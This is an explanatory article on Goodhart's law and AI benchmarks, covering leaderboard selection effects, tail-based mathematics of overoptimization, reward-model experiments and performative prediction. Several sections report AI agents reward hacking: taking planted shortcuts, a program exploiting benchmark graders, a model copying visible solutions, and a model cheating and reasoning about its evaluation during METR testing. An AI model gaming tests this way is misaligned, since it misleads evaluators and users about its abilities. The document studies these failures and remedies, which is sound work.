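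Singh and colleagues tried to directly measure the effect of training toward Arena. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

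Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. Arena objects that no people voted in the experiment, so the result may not describe the leaderboard. The choice of MMLU is also a problem because it hardly tests conversation, so a model could get better at answering people's questions while its MMLU score stayed flat. A better check would be to have people judge the three copies on conversations from another source.

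The experiment does make it likely that Arena data help raise an Arena score. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a developer with the December prompts had some of January's in advance. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received less than a third.

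### Adversarial: exploiting the score

In the adversarial type, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. The agent may be a person, a company or the AI model under test.

One version requires only that the agent know how the regulator will choose. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's proxy as $M_R = G_R + X$, where $X$ is the part of the score unrelated to the regulator's goal $G_R$. The agent selects for $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, favouring options that do well on both $X$ and its own goal $G_A$. For example, a developer might promote the models that are both profitable and good at impressing judges. A customer who then picks the model with the highest score also serves the developer's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the case closest to Campbell's law.

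In another version, the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. The agent's new goal is its old one plus the proxy:

$$G_A^{\text{new}} = G_A^{\text{old}} + M_R.$$

This is called the cobra effect, after a doubtful story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. When reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, it can reward exploiting a poorly designed test as readily as doing the task.

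*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on building a program that made predictions from a table of data and improving its score on a public test. The researchers had planted a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a hidden set. The final program relied on such a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, although Kimi's rate is low partly because it often recorded no experiments.

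Warning the agents against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Prasad and colleagues used two language models to decide which runs counted, and a third, unrelated model gave a similar total of 59.5%. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary tasks, since the researchers built these tasks to contain tempting shortcuts. Most agents usually resisted the shortcuts in one of the three tasks, where the data contained nothing to learn.

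An agent can also attack the scoring itself. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a program that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to do this. They ran it on eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents, which test tasks such as repairing software or using a computer. The program solved no tasks, yet it scored 100% or almost 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (general assistance) and 73% on OSWorld (desktop tasks).

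*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a later paper by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), extended the work to ten benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine. These results show that the scoring had little protection against exploits. They don't show how often the published scores of commercial models come from exploits, because the Berkeley program was built only to exploit benchmarks. But exploits do occur in published results, and Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from solutions left where it could read them. Without those answers its score would have been about 61%, or higher if it could have solved some of those tasks without copying.

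METR had the same difficulty estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
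|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

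METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a count of cheating depends partly on the test.

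A model may also recognize a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

### Which remedy fits which type

| Type | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Retest on fresh items, publish every variant's score, discount extreme results | Lasting advantages from the test's format |
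| Extremal | Add tasks in the new range, or report only that the model exceeds the old one | Uncertainty until the new tasks exist |
| Causal | Adjust for irrelevant causes, or test the capability in another form | Causes that nobody has identified |
| Adversarial | Protect the scoring, keep a hidden test set, inspect how the model got its answers | Exploits that nobody has found |

Singh and colleagues want Arena to counter selective reporting by publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants each developer may test at once, perhaps to three. Arena preferred to rely on new votes. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to label the released model's score provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes. New votes remove the effect of luck, but slowly if the old votes still count. A model chosen on 2,000 lucky votes would keep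 half of its undeserved lead after 2,000 more. Publishing every score is the stronger remedy because readers could see how many variants the winner had beaten and estimate how much luck had helped it.

More votes would not correct for a style that voters like. Another 100,000 votes on Meta's experimental model would only have made its high rank more certain. Style control is the right kind of remedy, but it can adjust only for features that its designers thought to include.

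Wang and colleagues had some success in protecting the scoring. They had one program search for exploits while another repaired the benchmark, in repeated rounds. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks open to exploitation fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of these, it fell to zero within three rounds, at least for the exploits their program could find. NIST, the American standards institute, likewise asks that the scoring of AI evaluations reflect what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the model. Protecting the scoring seems more worthwhile than instructing models not to cheat, which had little effect in the experiment by Prasad and colleagues.

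Many cases fit more than one type, as Manheim and Garrabrant expect. Testing 27 variants let Meta select for luck, and the experimental model's style gave that model a causal advantage. The case may also be adversarial, depending on whom we treat as the regulator. If Meta used Arena votes to decide what to build and misled itself about quality, the effect was causal. If Meta knew that the votes overstated quality and wanted the ranking anyway, the effect was adversarial, because Meta was working against the people who relied on the leaderboard.

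METR's figure of over 270 hours is both adversarial and extremal. The model's cheating raised the estimate far beyond the range that the tasks could support. Even without the cheating, METR would have too few long tasks to measure a model that could really do them. Adding long tasks would not help if the next model could exploit their scoring.

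## How hard a benchmark can be optimized before it misleads

The same benchmark scores may be good enough for a customer who wants to rule out the worst half of the models on sale, but misleading for a developer who wants to pick the best of a thousand candidate versions. Several papers since 2024 derive mathematically when selecting by an imperfect measure stops helping. This depends heavily on how common very large errors are, which the overall correlation between score and capability doesn't show.

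El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same sum as Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional type, $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is again the score and $G$ the capability, but they don't require the discrepancy $\xi$ to be normal. They assume at first that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so strong and weak models are equally likely to get a flattering score. If $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal is

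$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

Errors that vary a fifth as much as capability does give a correlation of 0.98.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from the average. Human height has light tails because many people are ten centimetres taller than average, but nobody is two metres taller. Wealth has a heavy upper tail, since a few people own thousands of times the average. Formally, a tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

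In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values beyond four standard deviations also lie beyond five. In an exponential distribution, the chance of going one unit further is the same however far out a value already is. A power law, with density proportional to $x^{-\beta}$, has a heavy tail. With $\beta = 3.5$, about 18% of the values beyond any large point are more than double it.

An entry can reach a very high score through high capability, a large discrepancy between its score and its capability, or some of each. If capability and discrepancy are both normally distributed, the most likely explanation is some of each, because an extreme value of either is so rare. If only the discrepancy has a heavy tail, the most likely explanation is a huge discrepancy.

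### Selecting the top fraction

Suppose someone keeps only the fraction $\alpha$ of entries with the highest scores. Choosing the best of 27 variants, for example, corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 4%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask how well the measure still tracks the goal within that group:

$$\rho_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(G, M)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(G)\,\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(M)}}$$

The subscript means only the top fraction counts. A Goodhart effect is called weak if further optimization is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful.

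Exponentially distributed errors produce the weak case. If capability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average capability of the chosen entries rises as selection narrows, then levels off, and from that point $\rho_\alpha$ is exactly zero. Entries that clear a high threshold exceed it by the same amount on average, whatever their capability, so differences among the top scores carry no information about capability.

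Normal errors do much less damage. The correlation among the top scorers falls toward zero, but only about as fast as

$$\rho_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}}.$$

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the measure remains a good guide as long as $\alpha$ is larger than roughly $e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}$. For an overall correlation of 0.99, that allows selecting one entry in 50 billion. Average capability keeps rising even after the correlation has become small. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) named this the benign case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, and the regressional effect is an example of it.

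Power-law errors can give the strong case. With capability again between 0 and 1, the average capability of the chosen entries first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to 0.5, where it stood before any selection. Consider the entries of capability $g$ that clear a high threshold $m$. Their average score is

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

A weaker entry needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and when errors follow a power law, the typical overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed. Among the top scorers, weaker entries therefore tend to score higher, and the correlation between quality and score can fall to about −0.5.

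Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If independent errors have a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value approaches its original average as selection gets harder. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. They call the first outcome catastrophic, although it is no worse than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi would call it weak, because they reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum.

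Heavy-tailed errors are harmless if capability has a heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that in this case, when both follow power laws, $\rho_\alpha$ approaches 1 as selection narrows, so the measure gets better.

### A rule of thumb, and a correction

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than $\varepsilon$, which in terms of the overall correlation is

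$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}.$$

If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with the quality it is meant to measure, selection by score should be no more selective than about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures of anything complicated could reach.

These limits are stricter than the mathematics requires. The paper gives the variance of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 as 1 instead of 1/12, and its formula for the size of the error multiplies by $\sqrt{12}$ instead of dividing by it. With these mistakes corrected, average capability stops rising at about $\alpha = \varepsilon/\sqrt{12}$ for exponential errors, and at roughly the same point for small power-law errors. A correlation of 0.9 then allows selecting the top 14%, and 0.99 allows selecting the top 4%. Selecting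 the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.9994.

Even the corrected rule applies only to a goal with a fixed range and errors with fairly long tails. With normal errors, selection never starts to do harm. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where goal and error both follow power laws and $\varepsilon$ is 1/256, the strong effect appears only when selection keeps about one entry in four million.

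### A leaderboard with a few exploiters

Benchmarks can also fail more abruptly. Suppose a large pool of entries has normally distributed capability, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. For 99% of them, the score is capability plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. The other 1% score exactly 100 by exploiting the grader, as agents have done on real benchmarks, and are no more capable than average.

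The correlation between score and capability is 0.93 across the whole pool, which most people would consider the mark of a good test, but the score is a less reliable guide to capability near the top.

| Entries selected | Share that exploited the grader | Average capability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 5% | 70 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 74 |
| Top 5% | 20% | 75 |
| Top 2% | 50% | 70 |
| Top 1% | About 95% | 53 |

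Selecting entries by benchmark score raises their average capability until about the top 5%, after which stricter selection lowers it. The top 1% are hardly better on average than entries drawn at random. If the noise were purely normal and the correlation were still 0.93, the top 1% would have an average capability of 87.

No rule based on the correlation alone could distinguish these two pools. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's published rule would stop at the top 40%, where average capability is only 64, and the corrected rule would stop at about the top 12%. The correlation among the selected entries is not a reliable signal for stopping either, because it is already about −0.5 within the top 5%, which is the best place to stop. A negative $\rho_\alpha$ is a reason not to rank the chosen entries by score, but it does not show that choosing them was a mistake.

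### When errors depend on capability

An exploiter with a capability of 30 has a discrepancy of 70, while one with a capability of 70 has a discrepancy of 30. Because discrepancy depends on capability in this example, the theorems that assume the two are independent don't apply.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption in two cases. In the first, goal and discrepancy are both normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and a covariance $c$ that need not be zero. If $a$ is larger than $b$, the average goal above a high threshold $m$ still rises without limit:

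$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

Here $G$ and $M$ are measured from their averages. For the honest entries on the leaderboard, each extra point of score corresponds to about 0.96 extra points of capability. If stronger models also tended to have more flattering errors, with a correlation of 0.5, this would fall to 0.89. If the errors instead tended to flatter weaker models to the same degree, it would rise to 1.07, because stronger models' errors would tend to lower their scores. In both cases a higher score still indicates a stronger model. This depends on the condition on the variances, because without it $a + c$ could be negative and a higher score would indicate a weaker model.

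In their second case, the discrepancy has a power-law tail and is largest for the entries with the lowest goal values. The average goal value falls to zero, its minimum, and falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, which seems to reverse the earlier lesson about which tails are dangerous. This happens because a lighter tail makes a discrepancy of a given size rarer, so only worse entries have one.

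However, this comparison uses a fixed score threshold, and fewer entries pass it when the tail is lighter. The difference disappears if we compare equal fractions of the pool instead. In this example, the average goal value of the top 1% is about 0.01 whatever the tail, compared with 1 for the whole pool. The average falls because the worst entries get the largest errors.

Light tails give no protection against that. Kwa and colleagues describe a true value with a standard normal distribution, where entries within one standard deviation of the average receive normal errors and all others receive none. The errors average zero at every level of true value. But very high scores come almost entirely from middling entries with lucky errors, so no amount of selection pushes the expected true value above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

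El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much users come to want what they have already seen. Across the 100,000 settings they drew, the designers' measure of user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value. Yet the setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They present this result as suggestive because they built the designers' mistake into the simulation.

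### What happened with reward models

The most direct experiments on this question use reward models. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer, then train a language model to earn high predicted scores. They thus optimize heavily against a proxy, much as they do when they train toward a benchmark.

In an early experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people to provide true scores to compare with the proxy scores. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's judgments, then optimized language models against the proxies. They measured optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's answers have moved from those of the original model. Keeping only the top fraction $\alpha$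 of answers gives a divergence of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so keeping the top 1% gives about 4.6.

The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Developers often penalize divergence as a safeguard, but in this experiment the penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence.

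*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments as its measure of true quality, so the true score was itself a proxy.

The tail theorems suggest that these reward models had heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for this, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of text fragments, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 more natural sequences generated by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, but the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores and found no scores large enough to cause the catastrophic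 case.

Light-tailed errors that were independent of true quality should have prevented over-optimization, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on true quality. Training toward high scores may lead a model to give unusual answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which strong optimization produces kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Kwa and colleagues concede that Gao and colleagues' reward models may simply have had heavier tails than the open ones. They also had no true scores for comparison, so they measured the tails of the reward models' scores and inferred those of the errors.

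*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports work by Khalaf and colleagues in which, as optimization increases, the true score may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that optimizing a proxy with even a little information about the true goal can improve results if the optimization is limited enough, although a sufficiently capable optimizer would cause disaster with the same proxy.

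It is disputed whether anyone can find the safe limit in advance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, and that the strong case is the plausible default under strong optimization because discrepancies are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. This last argument is a reasonable warning about unknown errors, but it does not establish how often real errors are harmful.

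The claim about the breaking point is too strong for at least one setting. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. With $N$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$, the gain in true score was roughly proportional to

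$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln N,\, K\}}.$$

The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Optimization thus stops helping once the divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million only doubles the useful divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues could locate this limit because they had the gold model's scores, but a developer without a trusted measure of quality cannot fit such a curve.

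### Measuring the tails of a benchmark

These results don't apply directly to benchmarks. A score between 0 and 100 can exceed capability $G$ by at most $100 - G$, so no benchmark has the infinite tails that the theorems assume. Kwa and colleagues suggest treating a bounded distribution as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed curve over its range. But in the leaderboard example, the benchmark misled only because of a small cluster of entries at the maximum, so even this may be the wrong property to look for.

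The upper limit on scores also makes the possible gain from an exploit depend on a model's true capability. A model with a true success rate of 95% can gain at most five points, while a weak model can gain nearly a hundred. But finding an exploit may take skill. If the exploiters on the leaderboard had an average capability of 75 instead of 50, the top 1% would have an average capability of about 76 instead of 53, and selecting them would be a much smaller mistake.

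The tail theorems describe selection from a fixed pool, but training also changes the pool. If training rewarded the exploit and the share of exploiters grew from 1% to 5%, the overall correlation would fall from 0.93 to 0.77, and nearly all of the top 5% would be exploiters.

Nobody seems to have measured the distribution of discrepancies for a real benchmark. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on which tasks have heavy tails. The data would have to pair each entry's score with a trustworthy estimate of its capability, such as its result on fresh tasks graded by people. Fresh tasks with the old grader would not be enough, because an exploit that fooled the grader before would work again.

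With such pairs, researchers could take all discrepancies above a value $x$ and calculate their average excess over $x$. As $x$ increases, this average shrinks for a normal tail, stays constant for an exponential one and grows in proportion to $x$ for a power law. A separate cluster of exploiters would show up as a bump. Researchers would need to repeat the calculation for strong and weak models to see whether the discrepancies depend on capability. They would also need to allow for noise in the second test, which would otherwise make the errors look more widely spread.

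They would also need many entries. If 1% of entries exploit the grader, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A public leaderboard may not have enough entries, and it is not a random sample, since developers choose which variants to publish. The most useful records are the scores of every candidate developers tried, including those they discarded.

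## Measures that change what they measure

Developers decide how to train their models after they learn which scores will matter, so the errors in those scores depend on what people use them for. The mathematics of selection leaves this out because it takes the errors as given. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and computer scientists have since applied similar ideas to automated predictions and AI leaderboards.

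### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, economists commonly estimated how the economy had behaved and used the estimates to compare future policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that such comparisons are invalid. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the behaviour that produced the old data.

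One of his examples is the Phillips curve, a statistical relation in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Some economists concluded that a government could get permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas describes firms that see the price of their own product rise but can't tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. They produce more if the rise is larger than the inflation they expected. In simplified notation, total output is

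$$y_t = \bar{y} + k\,(i_t - \pi),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is normal output, $i_t$ is inflation and $\pi$ is the inflation that firms expect. If they expect 2% and $k$ is 0.5, a year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%. An economist with data from many such years would see a dependable relation. But if the government kept inflation at 4%, firms would come to expect 4% and the extra output would disappear. Even $k$ depends on policy. When inflation is erratic, firms attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less.

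In Lucas's general version, the numbers $\lambda$ describe the policy and the numbers $\theta(\lambda)$ describe people's behaviour under it. To forecast the effects of a new policy, an economist needs to know how $\theta$ varies with $\lambda$, not just its value under the old policy. That means looking for parameters that the policy does not alter, such as firms' ability to shift production from one period to another.

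This argument applies even to models that forecast well. Lucas noted that forecasters predicted the next few quarters well because they kept adjusting their equations as the economy drifted away from them. Their success didn't show that the equations could predict what would happen under a different policy. Keynesian economists doubted that the critique explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Settling that question takes evidence, because the argument establishes only that a relation can shift when policy changes, not how large the shift is.

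A new benchmark is like the Phillips curve before governments tried to use it. Suppose researchers test models whose developers had no stake in the result, and find that scores rise with some trusted measure of capability. If customers then start choosing models by score, developers have a financial reason to raise their scores, and the relation may no longer hold. Predicting what developers will do requires some account of their options and costs.

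### A developer with two kinds of effort

Imagine a developer who can put effort $a$ into work that raises capability and effort $b$ into work that raises only the score. A unit of $a$ adds one point to both. A unit of $b$ adds $w$ points to the score alone, so $w$ measures how well shortcuts pay. The developer earns $\lambda$ for each point of score and pays a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$, which makes each further unit of effort more expensive than the last. The developer's profit is

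$$\lambda(a + wb) - \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2).$$

It is highest when another unit of either effort would cost as much as it earns, which gives $a = \lambda$ and $b = \lambda w$. The score then rises by $\lambda(1 + w^2)$, while capability rises by only $\lambda$. The benchmark-specific gain, the part that does not carry over to other tests, makes up a share of

$$\frac{w^2}{1 + w^2}.$$

That share is 4% if $w$ is 0.2, 20% if $w$ is 0.5, half if $w$ is 1 and 80% if $w$ is 2.

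Before the score mattered, $\lambda$ was zero, so the developer made neither kind of effort and the score matched capability. Anyone who still assumes they match now overestimates capability by $\lambda w^2$. Because this error depends on the reward, as we would expect from Lucas's argument, the quantities to estimate are the cost of effort and $w$, which don't.

In this model, doubling the reward for higher scores doubles both the real improvement and the benchmark-specific gain. Rewarding higher scores therefore makes AI systems better but also inflates their scores.

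The effect on rankings depends on how developers differ. If only $\lambda$ differs between them, the developer with the larger reward has both the higher score and the more capable model, so the ranking survives. Now let developer A have $\lambda = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, and developer B $\lambda = 0.8$ and $w = 1$. A gains 1 point of capability and B gains 0.8, but their scores rise by 1.25 and 1.6. If they started level, B now ranks first with the weaker model. In general, B overtakes A in this way when

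$$1 < \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B} < \frac{1 + w_B^2}{1 + w_A^2}.$$

Singh and colleagues found that developers had unequal access to Chatbot Arena's data. Such unequal access may be one reason $w$ differs, because a developer with more of a test's past questions can probably gain more points from the same amount of practice.

### When customers learn to discount the score

Customers who notice that scores are inflated can rely on them less. But developers then gain less from a high score, so they change their training again, and the customers' adjustment no longer matches the inflation.

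Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky will charge a high interest rate, which makes it harder for the borrower to repay. Let $\varphi$ stand for the settings of a predictor. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\varphi)$ gives the distribution of cases that arises once people act on that predictor's output. The performative risk is the predictor's average error $\ell$ on the cases it helps to bring about:

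$$\mathrm{PR}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\varphi)}\,\ell(Z;\varphi).$$

A predictor is performatively optimal if no other has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on its own cases:

$$\varphi_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\varphi_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\varphi).$$

Anyone who collects fresh data under a stable predictor and fits the predictor again will get the same one back.

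In practice, people often fit a predictor, use it, collect new data and refit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if people's responses are mild enough. They measure the responses by a sensitivity $\varepsilon$, defined by

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\varphi), \mathcal{D}(\varphi')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \varphi - \varphi' \rVert.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. Retraining converges if

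$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the error as $\varphi$ varies, so a large $\gamma$ means the data clearly favour one setting. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is a half, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of its initial value.

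Without such conditions, retraining can continue forever without the predictions settling. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining swings between predictions of 0 and 1.

The two-effort model can be extended to show the same thing for a benchmark. Suppose customers estimate capability as $\varphi$ times the score, plus a constant, and pay developers in proportion to the estimate, so that $\lambda = \varphi$. Developers start with different capabilities and have different values of $w^2$, and the two are unrelated. Let $r$ be the variance of $w^2$ divided by the variance of initial capability. Real effort adds the same amount to every model, but shortcuts add $\varphi w^2$, which varies between developers and acts as noise. If customers later learn the true capabilities and refit, their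 new weight is

$$\varphi_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + r\varphi^2}.$$

With $r = 1$, customers who begin by taking scores at face value change the weight they give them from 1 to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and it eventually settles at 0.68. With $r = 9$, the weight goes from 1 to 0.10, 0.92 and 0.12, and eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. It alternates because developers exploit the benchmark while customers trust it, customers then mostly ignore it, and scores become informative again once developers have lost interest. The weight settles when $r$ is below 4 and alternates when $r$ is above 4.

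A stable weight is not necessarily the best one. With $r = 1$, the average squared error is lowest at a weight of 0.59, where it is 9% lower than at the stable weight of 0.68. But customers who used 0.59 would find that their own data favoured 0.74, and they would have to ignore that evidence to keep the lower error. They would also get slightly worse models, because a lower weight also reduces real effort. Performative risk leaves out this loss because it counts only errors of prediction. In general, Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal settings lie close together when responses are weak and the error is strongly convex. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart without such conditions.

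The theory fits real benchmarks only in part.

| Performative prediction | Counterpart for a benchmark | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor $\varphi$ | The test, its scoring and the weight people give it | Replacing a test is not a small change in a number |
| Distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\varphi)$ | The models that developers build in response | The map is supposed to stay fixed, but AI methods improve |
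| Performative risk | Average error in the capability inferred from scores | Evaluators rarely learn the true capability |
| Retraining | Revising the test or the weight it gets | Revisions are few, and so are the leading developers |
| Stable point | A test whose results give no reason to revise it | Saturation may force a revision anyway |
| Sensitivity $\varepsilon$ | How much developers alter their training after a small change in the rule | A tiny lead can bring a large reward |

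The lack of true outcomes is probably the worst problem. A bank eventually learns who repaid, but customers who never learn what a model could actually do can't calculate a new weight, so they may trust an inflated score for years. The assumption of a fixed map is also hard to accept, because it requires the same test to lead to the same models whenever people use it.

### Which rules reward real improvement

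Perdomo and colleagues apply their theory to strategic classification, the study of people who change their observable features to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant might close some credit accounts to look safer. Researchers in this field usually assume that such changes do not affect the true outcome, so the applicant is no more likely to repay. In the two-effort model, every response would then be $b$.

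Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that people sometimes respond to a rule by improving themselves, and work out when a rule can encourage only that. Their main example is a teacher who sees only an exam mark and a homework mark. An hour of studying adds two units to each. An hour of cheating adds three units to the exam mark, and an hour of copying answers adds three to the homework mark. If only the exam counted, a student who cared only about marks would cheat. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds four units in total and either shortcut adds three, so the student studies. If every hour of effort adds the same amount, the student will study as long as neither piece of work counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

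To get the same marks without an hour of studying, the student needs two thirds of an hour of cheating and two thirds of an hour of copying, which together take longer than the hour of studying. If each shortcut added five units per hour, 0.8 hours of shortcuts would replace an hour of studying, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get the student to study at all. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, this exchange rate between shortcuts and studying determines whether any such scheme can work. They also prove that if one works, a simple weighted sum of the marks does too.

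AI developers face a similar choice when general training raises scores on several benchmarks but each shortcut works on only one. A benchmark can be useful in such a set even if shortcuts beat general training on it, as long as no shortcut works on every benchmark in the set.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's student has a fixed number of hours, so time spent cheating is time not spent studying. The developer in the two-effort model had separate costs for each kind of effort and always did some of both. If the two compete for the same staff and computers, the cost becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2) + \kappa ab$, where $\kappa$ runs from 0 for no competition to 1 for complete competition. As long as neither effort comes out negative,

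$$a = \frac{\lambda(1 - \kappa w)}{1 - \kappa^2}, \qquad b = \frac{\lambda(w - \kappa)}{1 - \kappa^2}.$$

If $\kappa$ and $w$ are both 0.5, shortcuts aren't worth the effort and the whole gain is real. If $w$ is 1, with $\kappa$ unchanged, the developer puts $0.67\lambda$ each into real effort and shortcuts, so a third of the real improvement is lost. If $w$ is 2, real effort stops. Competition for resources thus makes a well-protected test safer and a poorly protected one more harmful. A designer also doesn't have to eliminate every shortcut, because developers will ignore those that raise the score too little.

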